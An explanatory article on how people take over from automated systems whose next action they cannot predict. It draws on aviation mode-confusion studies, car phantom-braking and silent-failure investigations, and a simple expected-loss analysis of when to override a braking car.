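# Taking over from an automated system without knowing what it was about to do

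## What it means to take over when the machine's next action is unknown

In a takeover, a person resumes a task that a machine was performing or directing. Pilots take over from autopilots, drivers from driver-assistance systems, plant operators from automatic controllers, and computer users from AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. Many takeovers are routine, as when a pilot who had planned to land by hand switches off the autopilot. Takeovers are harder when the person cannot tell what the machine is about to do, because they have to act against it or in its place without knowing what it was in the middle of doing.

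In one simple case, some Tesla cars braked at highway speed when the lane ahead looked empty to the driver. The cars were under adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated this "phantom braking" from February 2022 to June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the complaints typically described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle in their lane that could have triggered the braking, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions.

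NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes may have activated with no apparent obstruction ahead. Of 347 reports that may relate to the fault, 24 involved a crash and one involved a death.

### Mode, goal, next action and reason

The Tesla driver knows that the car is slowing and that the road looks clear, but may not know four other things.

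- The machine's *mode* is the setting that determines how it responds to inputs and events. The driver may have switched on speed control alone, or speed control and steering together.
- Its *goal* is the state it is working toward, which here might be a slightly lower speed or a standstill.
- Its *next action* might be to brake harder, to hold the new speed or to accelerate again.
- Its *reason* might be a shadow, a car in the next lane, or a real hazard that the driver has missed. (That last possibility is what makes the decision to override a hard one.)

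A person can have some of these without the others. The driver may know that cruise control is on and that its target is 70 mph, but not know why the car is slowing or when it will stop slowing. For someone about to take over, the next action usually matters most, and the other three matter largely because they help to predict it. A driver who knew that a shadow had caused the braking would be less surprised if the car braked again at the next bridge. The term *opaque next action* means that a person cannot tell what the machine will do next, whatever they know of its present state.

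Airline pilots described this ignorance decades ago. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Three questions from that work became famous: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" from their own work with crews. The questions do not match the four kinds of ignorance one to one. "What is it doing?" covers both mode and goal, since a pilot who feels the aircraft descend wants to know which descent mode is active and at what altitude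 the descent will end.

Even professional pilots may not know what an autopilot will do next, because that depends on its mode and its targets. An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold targets such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent, and its mode determines which targets apply and how the aircraft meets them. In one descent mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of descent while engine power controls the speed. In another, the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds the speed by lowering or raising the nose, so the rate of descent varies. Pilots also enter instructions in two places. On Airbus aircraft, as *Aircraft automation made simple* explains, one panel takes targets for immediate guidance and the flight management computer takes targets for the current and later phases of the flight, so the aircraft's next action can depend on something a pilot typed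 in much earlier.

A briefing note from the Flight Safety Foundation lists three questions a pilot should be able to answer at any time: what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing that, and what did I plan for it to do next? These questions all start from the pilot's own instructions, and they work well as long as the pilot can trace the machine's behaviour to those instructions.

### Why the next action can be hard to see

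Sometimes the machine changes mode without a command. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident that happened to Degani. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set his car's cruise control to 40 mph. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and slow for a curve into a busy intersection. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again. He lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

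Andre and Degani's analysis is useful well beyond cruise control. To anticipate a machine's next behaviour, they argued, a person needs three things: a complete and accurate model of its states and of the transitions between them, a way to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of which state it is in now. Degani's car failed him on the state. It had no indicator for an engaged cruise control, and the switches sat in the same position whether the system was merely on or was engaged and waiting beneath the driver's override. Lifting the foot would lead to coasting in one state and to a surge in the other. So even a driver with a *perfect* model of the system could not have predicted which would happen. (The argument assumes that drivers should not have to rely on memory. A driver who remembered pressing the button ten miles back would have seen the surge coming.)

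An aircraft's automated system can change its status and behaviour based on its internal logic, the conditions it senses and how it interprets the pilot's inputs. Woods and Sarter called these "indirect mode changes".

In other cases the machine follows a stored plan that the person cannot readily see. A flight management computer stores the route and vertical profile of the whole flight. Pilots could follow the horizontal part on a moving map. Woods and Sarter considered the map a tremendous success, but in 1998 they were still calling for something comparable for the vertical part. They distinguished the *availability* of data, meaning its presence somewhere in the cockpit, from its *observability*, which concerns the mental work needed to extract meaning from it. In the subtitle of *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) similarly blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction, not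 "overautomation".

Learned systems raise a different difficulty, because there may be no readable plan to display. A neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking gets its behaviour from training on examples. Engineers do not write its rules, and nothing inside it need correspond to a statement like "slow down for the shadow". Some of these systems do compute a path for the next few seconds, and a screen can draw that path, but the drawing gives no reason and the path may change a moment later. The phantom-braking case gives some idea of how hard a reason can be to recover from outside. After four years, with data from the manufacturer, NHTSA reported that some of the behaviour aligned with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. (It did not trace the braking to a learned component, so the case is only suggestive here.)

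Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the person can follow, even when that is not the most technically efficient way. Developers tend to choose a learned system because it outperforms rules that people can read, and in making that choice they give up Bainbridge's condition.

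The remedy depends on why the person taking over can't tell what the system was about to do. A better display can reveal a plan or state that was hidden, but it is much less clear what a display should show when the system has no plan in a form that a person could read.

### How a takeover begins

Who starts the takeover depends partly on who was supposed to be watching. For cars, the usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Choi writes in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* that the driver remains in charge at this level. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may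 look away but must stay ready to resume driving.

The levels sort systems by how they divide responsibility between the driver and the car, so a system that looks very capable can still have a low level. Mercedes has a system that can drive from a starting point to a destination through city streets, but it is Level 2, so the driver must pay attention and keep hands on the wheel (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving, starting with an updated 2028 Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025. A mandatory Chinese standard, due to take effect in July 2027, will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*).

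A takeover can begin in three ways. The machine may request it, which is the characteristic case at Level 3. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes the sequence. The system is driving, and the driver may be watching a video, when the car meets a situation outside the conditions it was designed for. The system issues a takeover request and begins a fallback action such as slowing down. The driver stops watching the video, works out what is going on and makes a first deliberate input. The interval from request to input is the takeover time, which has a large literature.

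The person can also start the takeover, as the Tesla drivers did with the accelerator. No signal comes first, so the takeover depends on the person noticing that something is wrong.

The machine can also force a takeover by disconnecting, as an autopilot may do when it loses valid airspeed readings. This can follow a long period when nothing seemed wrong, because automation can compensate for a growing problem without any sign to the crew. Ice on one wing or a weakening engine makes the aircraft pull to one side, and the autopilot keeps correcting until it nears the limit of what it can do. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared, resulting in what Woods and Sarter called a bumpy transfer of control.

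The role of the machine's next action depends on how the takeover begins. When the person starts it, the machine is still acting, and the person may work against its next move. When the machine drops out, it has no next action, and the person urgently needs to know what it had been doing until then, such as holding the aircraft straight against ice. A takeover request falls between these cases, since the system is still driving for a few seconds and the driver may not know what prompted the request.

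### What the person brings to the takeover

Human-factors researchers call what the person needs *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's widely used account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The driver of the braking car has the first. Not knowing the machine's mode, goal or reason is a gap in understanding, and not knowing its next action is a gap in projection. People can therefore watch a machine attentively and read every instrument correctly, yet still be unready to take over.

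Bainbridge explained why automation tends to widen these gaps. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including stepping in when things go wrong. But skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with the fewest possible actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of watching the automatic controls, Bainbridge argued, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or a misjudged input. Since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, an operator whose skill has faded must do a job that requires more skill than average.

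Operators who take over from automation also know less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system does not have that time and must act on minimal information. Watching more closely cannot make up for this, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

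Bainbridge's paper draws on a handful of earlier studies to make an argument mainly about process plants. She did not measure takeovers herself, so although her reasoning applies easily to other machines, other studies are needed to estimate the size of the effect. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI assistants and acknowledges that very little is known about how handing parts of a job to them will affect users' skills.

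### Advising and acting

The systems discussed so far operate the controls themselves. An *advisory system* instead recommends actions that a person then carries out, such as a drug dose for a doctor to give or a route for a driver to take. SAE International excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn from its levels of driving automation, reasoning that they neither automate any of the driving nor change the driver's role in it.

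The practical difference is that a braking car keeps braking if the person does nothing, while a recommended dose is not given until someone gives it. A person who departs from advice therefore has nothing to disconnect and no half-finished manoeuvre to take over. Because they already have the controls, they only take back the direction of the task.

Advice still has drawbacks. Bainbridge argued that people react more slowly and act less coherently when they follow advice than when they work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that following advice gives them no practice at thinking the problem through. The reason for the advice can also be unclear. A doctor who does not know why the program suggested a dose cannot easily tell whether the dose reflects something in the patient's record or is a mistake.

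## Noticing that the automation is not doing what was expected

A driver whose car brakes for no reason feels it at once. Other unexpected behavior is harder to notice. The system may change what it is doing with little outward sign, or it may fail to do something, in which case everything carries on as before. When the person has to start the takeover, any delay in noticing leaves less time to act.

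An *automation surprise* is a person's discovery that the automation is doing something they did not expect, so the term covers only cases that someone noticed. Much of the evidence consists of surprises that pilots remember, which makes it more useful for describing the unexpected behavior people notice than for estimating how often they miss it.

### What pilots could not predict

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported three linked studies of pilots on the Boeing 737-300. The first was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The incidents the pilots described are more useful than these percentages, which may well be too high because few pilots replied and those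 with an incident to describe had more reason to.

The largest group concerned vertical navigation, in which the aircraft follows the vertical profile stored in the flight management computer. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to stay on it. One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet on instructions from air traffic control, instead of the planned 31,000, and had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The first sign of a problem was that the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning. By the time the crew worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent late, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the path, which set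 off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

Another 28 reports concerned indirect mode changes. In most of these, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, and when the airspeed drifted out of its target range, the system switched modes to protect the speed. The rate of climb or descent could then change sharply without anyone having touched anything.

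For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews during fifteen training sessions. The pilots learned routine operations quickly but could not always apply that knowledge to other situations. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle (which sets engine power automatically) does during a normal takeoff, but have trouble predicting what it would do if the crew abandoned the takeoff.

The third study tested such gaps directly. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience of highly automated cockpits, and six were about to finish their training. Sarter and Woods included events that the earlier studies suggested would cause pilots trouble, and they asked the pilots questions when they were not busy.

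- Before takeoff, they asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still advancing the throttles, and it will advance them again if the pilot merely pulls them back. Sixteen of the twenty did not mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure.
- Only five pilots expected both of the important mode indications that appear during the takeoff roll.
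- Only five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.
- At about 3,000 feet on the final approach, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway. Its indicator and the associated guidance bars disappeared from the display that the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to realise.

The first three results come from answers to questions, so they show what pilots could predict rather than what they would have noticed. The glideslope result is about noticing, but the observers did not time it, so "several minutes" is an impression. It is still alarming, because an aircraft at 3,000 feet, descending at a typical 700 feet a minute, is about four minutes from the ground.

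Pilots tend to miss mode changes they did not predict, because they do not watch the mode display continuously. It hardly changes for most of a flight, so they look at it when they expect a change. Sarter and Woods used this to explain part of the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which at that point in the flight also switched the autopilot to an idle-power descent mode. In their account, the pilot probably did not expect a mode change, so did not look for one. The crew discovered it ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

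Experienced pilots made some of these errors less often. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target without activating a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the control panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start to descend. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," which suggests that pilots may be unaware of gaps in their own knowledge.

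### What accidents and ordinary flights add

Twenty years later, a joint working group of regulators, companies and researchers gave the US Federal Aviation Administration a much broader review, the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Sarter and Woods were both members, so it is not a wholly independent check on their work. The group coded 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports that pilots and controllers had filed. It also had data from trained observers who had sat in the cockpit on 9,155 ordinary flights.

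Mode selection errors were involved in 27% of the accidents, or about seven. In more than half, investigators concluded that the pilots were "out of the control loop" and therefore not ready to take over when necessary. In roughly a quarter, the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. The group warned that these figures describe only the accidents it selected as relevant. Investigators also had to infer the pilots' states of mind after the crash.

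The cockpit observations are valuable because an observer can record errors that the crew never notices. In these observations, the way pilots used modes contributed to over 40% of the poor or marginal ratings for use of automation, both in the climb and in the descent and landing. Some airlines had responded to mode confusion by having pilots call out every mode change. Even correct callouts did not completely protect crews, since a pilot can read a mode aloud without working out what it will do to the flight path. The crews who avoided confusion did so by knowing more than the procedures required and by briefing each other on what the automation was going to do.

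The observers also found that crews often skipped or hurried their cross-checks, which rarely led to problems with the flight path. The systems are so reliable that a careful check almost never finds an error. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

### Complacency or reframing?

Robert de Boer and colleagues surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, recruited through the pilots' association, websites and preflight briefings, to find out how often surprises happen in routine flying. They estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. In 90% of cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots described 180 events, one of which damaged the aircraft. On those figures, a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

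In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) then used the survey to compare two explanations. In the first, from Parasuraman and Manzey, an operator comes to trust a machine too much after it has worked well for a long time. The operator gives it less attention, or looks at the right display without taking in what is there. This habit grows stronger as long as nothing contradicts it, and the operator gradually loses track of the situation. Even a single failure may then reduce the operator's trust considerably.

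The other model, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, starts with the pilot's current explanation of what is going on. That explanation guides where the pilot looks and what the pilot expects to see, so small signs that don't fit are easy to ignore or explain away. Eventually the mismatch becomes too large, and the pilot is surprised. The pilot then questions the explanation and replaces it with one that fits, which is called *reframing*.

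Each model implies a different remedy. If complacency is the main problem, operators need to become more resistant to it. If pilots are mostly trying to make sense of a confusing machine, they need practice with ambiguous situations, and the machine needs to be easier to understand. De Boer and Dekker compared the models on three points and concluded that the reframing model fitted better on all of them, which seems too strong a conclusion.

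De Boer and Dekker asked pilots who had discovered the surprise. The pilots themselves had in 89% of cases, an alerting system in 7% and a colleague in 5%. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that a complacent pilot would need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. But a survey of surprises cannot include the ones that pilots never noticed. A pilot who unknowingly flew for ten minutes in the wrong mode and landed without incident had nothing to report. The questionnaire also asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which people say when they catch the problem themselves. So the 89% shows that pilots usually made the discovery in the surprises they remember, which is consistent with both models.

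The result on trust is better evidence for reframing. Of the 180 pilots who described an event, 59% reported no change in their trust, and only 9% rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. But the typical respondent had 7,500 hours of flying experience and, at three surprises a year, had probably been surprised many times. Such a pilot's trust may have settled long ago at a level that allowed for surprises.

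The argument about causes is the weakest. Pilots could tick several causes, and 63% ticked "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker read these answers as signs that the pilots did not understand the system, because aircraft systems are highly reliable. That may be true of many of the events, but it comes close to assuming what the survey was supposed to test. Apart from those answers, 19% of pilots blamed a lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, 12% too much trust or complacency, and 8% a lack of situation awareness. The gap between the first two is modest, and people do not readily see complacency in themselves.

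De Boer and Dekker acknowledged that self-reports have limits, including that pilots may prefer to remember solving the problem themselves. Their deeper objection to the first model is that words like "complacency" blame the operator without explaining anything. The cockpit observations suggest a fairer account of the same behaviour. A busy pilot who skips a check that has never found anything is using time fairly sensibly, even though skipping it could one day mean missing a real problem.

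The two models also conflict less than the comparison suggests. Reduced attention can explain why a pilot does not look at the evidence, while reframing explains how a pilot can look directly at it and still keep the old explanation. We can learn quite a lot from the survey about surprises that end in discovery, but very little about how long the pilot had been wrong before then.

### Silent failures on the road

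In a *silent failure*, the machine keeps operating wrongly without warning. A common and dangerous example for drivers is when a car does not slow for a stationary vehicle ahead. The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for catching this.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, software that steers a car and controls its speed through a device that owners fit themselves. The investigation covers about 30,000 comma.ai devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) quotes the agency's early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". NHTSA also drew attention to comma.ai's marketing. The company promised software that can drive for hours without intervention,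 but its small print required the driver to be ready to take over at all times.

One of the fatal crashes appears to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Toyota running a modified version of openpilot hit an empty, marked police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier crash. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Comma.ai warns on its website that a stationary vehicle in the lane may affect the performance of its cruise control, and that the software limits how hard it will brake.

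The investigation is at its first formal stage, and the modified software makes it harder to decide who is responsible. The investigation has not yet established what the drivers saw or when they realised that the car was not going to stop. The problem also affects larger companies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es under partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

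Even an attentive driver can react too late. The driver normally sees a stopped car ahead before feeling the automation brake, so when it fails to brake, the driver can't at first tell the failure from the usual delay. At 70 mph a car covers 31 metres a second, so a driver who waits two seconds to find out travels more than 60 metres. Phantom braking produces a jolt, but here the driver has to notice that an expected event is overdue, much as the pilots on the simulated approach had to notice that an indicator was no longer there.

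### What a person can check, and how each check fails

The mode display shows which rules the machine is following, but this helps only someone who looks at the right moment and knows what the mode will do. The display can also be easy to misread. Sarter and Woods described an aircraft in which pilots enter both the rate and the angle of descent through the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees, which at 140 knots is only about 620 feet a minute.

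A pilot can compare the machine's targets with what air traffic control has asked for, but it can be hard to know which target governs. On the 737-300, the altitude selected on the control panel overrides the profile in the flight management computer. If a crew programs the descent correctly but forgets to lower the altitude on the panel, the aircraft will fly level past the point where it should have started down. A partial match can also mislead pilots. One airline told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group about pilots who were tempted to program the wrong departure route because its tracks and distances looked correct. They were prepared to overlook the different waypoint names.

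The vehicle's behaviour is harder to misread, but signs of a problem often appear late, because the wrong mode may produce the right behaviour for some time. Designers have also removed some physical signs. In some cockpits the throttles no longer move when the automation changes the engine power, and there is less noise.

The absence of an alarm does not show that the automation is working, because the fault that causes the failure may also prevent the warning. AP's *Tesla faces new questions about how cars in self driving mode handle poor conditions* (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions in which Tesla's software did not quickly alert the driver to take control. The cameras were not picking out the hazards, so the software had little basis for an alert.

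A second person may catch what the first missed, unless both have the same wrong expectation. In the Dutch survey, however, colleagues discovered few of the surprises. A cross-check adds little if both pilots regard it as a formality.

The most useful check is probably to decide in advance what the machine should do next and by when. If an aircraft then fails to begin descending at the expected point, the crew notices immediately. The best crews did roughly this in the cockpit observations. But the check requires being able to predict the machine, and most of the pilots in the simulator could not do so for several ordinary phases of flight. A driver relying on a system like openpilot has even less information, and must decide how long to wait for the brakes without knowing whether the software has detected the car ahead.

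## Deciding whether to intervene and how much control to take back

A person who notices something wrong can ignore it, switch the machine off, or choose one of several smaller interventions. Some of the smaller interventions require more knowledge of the machine than switching it off does.

### The range of interventions

| Intervention | What the person needs to know | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
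| Let the machine continue | That its likely next action is safe enough, and for how long | When harm would come before the person could learn more |
| Query it, by reading its displays or asking for a reason | Where to look, and what the answer implies | When the machine gives no reason, or reading it takes too long |
| Correct one command, such as a target speed or altitude | Which command is producing the behaviour | When the commands are right and the fault is in the sensors or software |
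| Drop to a simpler mode | What that mode will do with the present targets | When there is no simpler mode, or it depends on the same faulty part |
| Order a safe stop | That stopping here is safer than going on | In flight, or where the only place to stop is a live traffic lane |
| Disconnect completely | How to disconnect, what the vehicle is doing now and how to control it by hand | When the person is incapacitated or cannot do the task unaided |

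Options further down the table give the person more control but don't always require them to know more. The crew whose aircraft stayed level past its descent point had to correct only one number, but first they had to work out which one. They could have disconnected the automation without diagnosing the problem, but then they would have had to fly the descent themselves. So someone who is confused by the machine but good at the task has a reason to take back more control than the fault requires, and someone who is out of practice has a reason to take back less.

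Drivers often start with the pedals or the wheel. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver carried on in the lane or behind another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun before the system disengaged. (How much of the system a press on a pedal leaves engaged varies between cars.)

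### When to override a brake

Suppose a car brakes on a road that looks empty, and the driver must either override the braking with the accelerator or allow it. Let *p* be the probability that the car has detected a real hazard that the driver has not seen. Let *H* be the average loss from overriding justified braking, and *F* the average loss from allowing false braking. *F* accounts for the small chance of a collision from behind.

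Overriding does harm only if the hazard is real, so its expected loss is *pH*. Allowing the brake does harm only if the hazard is not real, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Overriding is better when *pH* < (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* < *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If *H* is ten times *F*, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A driver who is 90% sure that the road is clear should therefore still let the car brake.

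The threshold depends heavily on the traffic behind. If nobody is following, *F* might be a hundredth of *H*, and the threshold falls to about 1%. If a truck is close behind, *F* might be half of *H*, and the threshold rises to a third. The same view of the road ahead can justify letting the car brake in one case and overriding it in the other, so a driver who has checked the mirror recently is much better placed to decide.

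When a car loses 20 mph over three seconds, a vehicle behind that doesn't slow down gets about 13 metres closer, then about 9 metres closer each second after that. At 70 mph, a truck following one second behind has a gap of about 31 metres, so it would hit the car after about five seconds if its driver did nothing.

NHTSA's phantom-braking investigation counted about 25,900 reported incidents and no collisions in a population of 695,000 Teslas, which suggests that *F* is usually small. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Drivers had typically pressed the accelerator, however, so the reports mostly show how much harm false braking does when someone cuts it short. The reports also can't be used to estimate *p*, because people complain about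 braking for nothing but have little reason to report justified braking.

So far the driver has had to choose at once. Waiting a second might settle the question, because the hazard may come into view or the car may pass the shadow and stop braking. Waiting does no harm if the hazard is real, since the car is already slowing for it, but otherwise it adds a second of false braking. Suppose the harm from that second is a fifth of *F*, *H* is still ten times *F*, and the driver will know the answer when the second is up. Overriding immediately is then better only if 10*p* < 0.2(1 − *p*), which lowers the threshold from 9% to about 2%. With a truck close behind, though, the harm from the extra second may be most of *F*, which removes most of the benefit of waiting. Waiting also doesn't help if the driver won't know any more a second later.

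A driver who knew the machine's reason would know whether the hazard was real and would always choose correctly. That information is therefore worth whatever the driver would otherwise expect to lose by making the better guess. The figures below use *F* = 1 and *H* = 10.

| Probability of a real hazard | Expected loss from overriding | Expected loss from allowing the brake | Most that knowing the reason could save |
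|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 9.1% (the threshold) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At 1%, the driver would override anyway, and knowing the reason would change that decision only once in a hundred times. At 90%, the driver would allow the brake anyway. The reason helps most near the threshold, where the two choices look equally bad. It can help at most this much, because a real message may not settle the question. "Slowing for vehicle ahead" would also appear if the car had mistaken a shadow for a vehicle, although it would still tell the driver where to look.

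### Do drivers choose this way?

Simulator experiments suggest that drivers can come close to the best choice without doing this algebra if they have a few seconds to decide. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) first asked 315 people in China to rate the gains and losses from different choices when picking a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. They then ran two simulator experiments, each with 54 participants, in which a car made suggestions and the driver decided what to do. They defined the best choice as the one with the highest rated gain after weighting by the car's accuracy. Drivers came close to it when they had more than 3.5 seconds. With less time, they tended to follow a simple, cautious rule, such as avoiding the other car whatever the system suggested.

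Phantom braking typically lasts one to three seconds, so most drivers would be in the hurried group. They would also know less than the participants did, because the simulated car announced its accuracy at the start. The cautious choice isn't obvious either, since overriding the brake risks a collision ahead and allowing it risks a collision behind. So it seems sensible to choose a rule beforehand, such as allowing the brake unless someone is close behind and the view ahead is good. A driver can also press the accelerator just far enough to soften the braking, which leaves some protection if the hazard is real.

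The possible harms are very different when the car *fails* to brake for a stopped vehicle. Braking needlessly usually does little harm, while relying on a car that has not detected the obstacle may kill someone. If needless braking is a thousandth as bad as a crash, the driver should brake once the chance that the car has missed the obstacle exceeds about 0.1%, at least when waiting any longer would use up the distance needed to stop.

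Drivers should also allow for the gap shrinking further after they act. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time-to-collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after disengagement on average. This doesn't show that taking over made things worse, since the gap was already closing and brakes take time to work.

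Using the same data, Wang and Zhou fitted a model to drivers' braking after takeovers, then used it to simulate a human driver in the period before. Disengagement was more likely when the car closed in faster, for the distance left, than the simulated driver would have. Perhaps drivers step in when the car does something they would not do themselves. That is quite a good rule for an opaque machine because it requires no knowledge of how the machine works, but it will also lead drivers to override a car that has detected something they haven't.

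### Stepping down a level

Pilots have a rule of thumb for when the automation confuses them. In April 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, gave a training lecture called "Children of the Magenta Line", after the colour in which cockpit displays draw the programmed route. According to Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA*, the lecture particularly targeted pilots' attempts to reprogram flight management computers when busy and short of time.

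Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation* (2020) recounts how Vanderburgh divided automation into three levels. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand. In the middle, the pilot gives the autopilot short-term targets such as a heading or a rate of descent. At the highest, the flight management computer directs the autopilot for hours at a time. When things go wrong or get complicated, the pilot should step down a level.

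When an air traffic controller changes the route while the computer is managing a descent, typing in the new route takes attention and can leave the aircraft in a different descent mode from the one the pilot had planned. Air Facts recommends selecting a rate of descent, and perhaps a heading, before typing. For a last-minute runway change, it recommends flying by hand. This advice works well when the pilot doesn't know what the computer was about to do. After setting a heading and a rate of descent, the pilot has a fair idea of what the aircraft will do for the next minute without having to work out the stored plan.

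There is less evidence for the advice to drop down a level of automation than its fame suggests. Vanderburgh's group attributed 68% of the accidents, incidents and violations it analysed to mismanaged automation. That figure is the airline's own judgement, and it doesn't show how often pilots would have done better at the next level down.

One objection is that changing modes adds work when the pilot has the least attention to spare, and that the new mode can also surprise the pilot. This could happen with the recommended rate-of-descent mode, since most of the indirect mode changes that pilots reported to Sarter and Woods began from a selected rate of climb or descent. A pilot who selects a rate and goes straight back to typing could easily miss such a change.

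Flying by hand avoids most of these mode changes but requires skill that the pilot may have lost. One pilot who commented on the Air Facts article wrote that stepping down can be frightening for someone already overloaded and badly out of practice. In 2012 Dave McKenney, director of pilot training programs at the Air Line Pilots Association, told a safety forum that crews were "not all adequately trained" to handle automated systems, especially in high-demand situations (Rosenkrans, 2012).

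Another commenter pointed out that pilots who step down to flying by hand may still depend on the computer. Many follow the flight director, which shows the pitch and bank the computer has calculated, so a wrong mode can still mislead them. To stop depending on the computer's guidance, they have to turn the flight director off or ignore it.

On balance, the advice seems right for pilots who have practised using the lower level of automation and know what it will do. Other pilots who follow it may no longer have to deal with a confusing machine, but may be left with a task they can't do well.

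### A pilot who did not want to disconnect

Pilots may also resist stepping down because they don't want to lose what they have set up. Dekker's *When the airplane is more technically advanced than you*, in the Winter 2012 issue of the air-safety magazine *HindSight*, describes flying alone in a small, highly automated aircraft. A controller had told him to climb, but the aircraft stayed at 2,500 feet while he searched for the autopilot's vertical speed mode. Reading the manuals beforehand had not helped him much.

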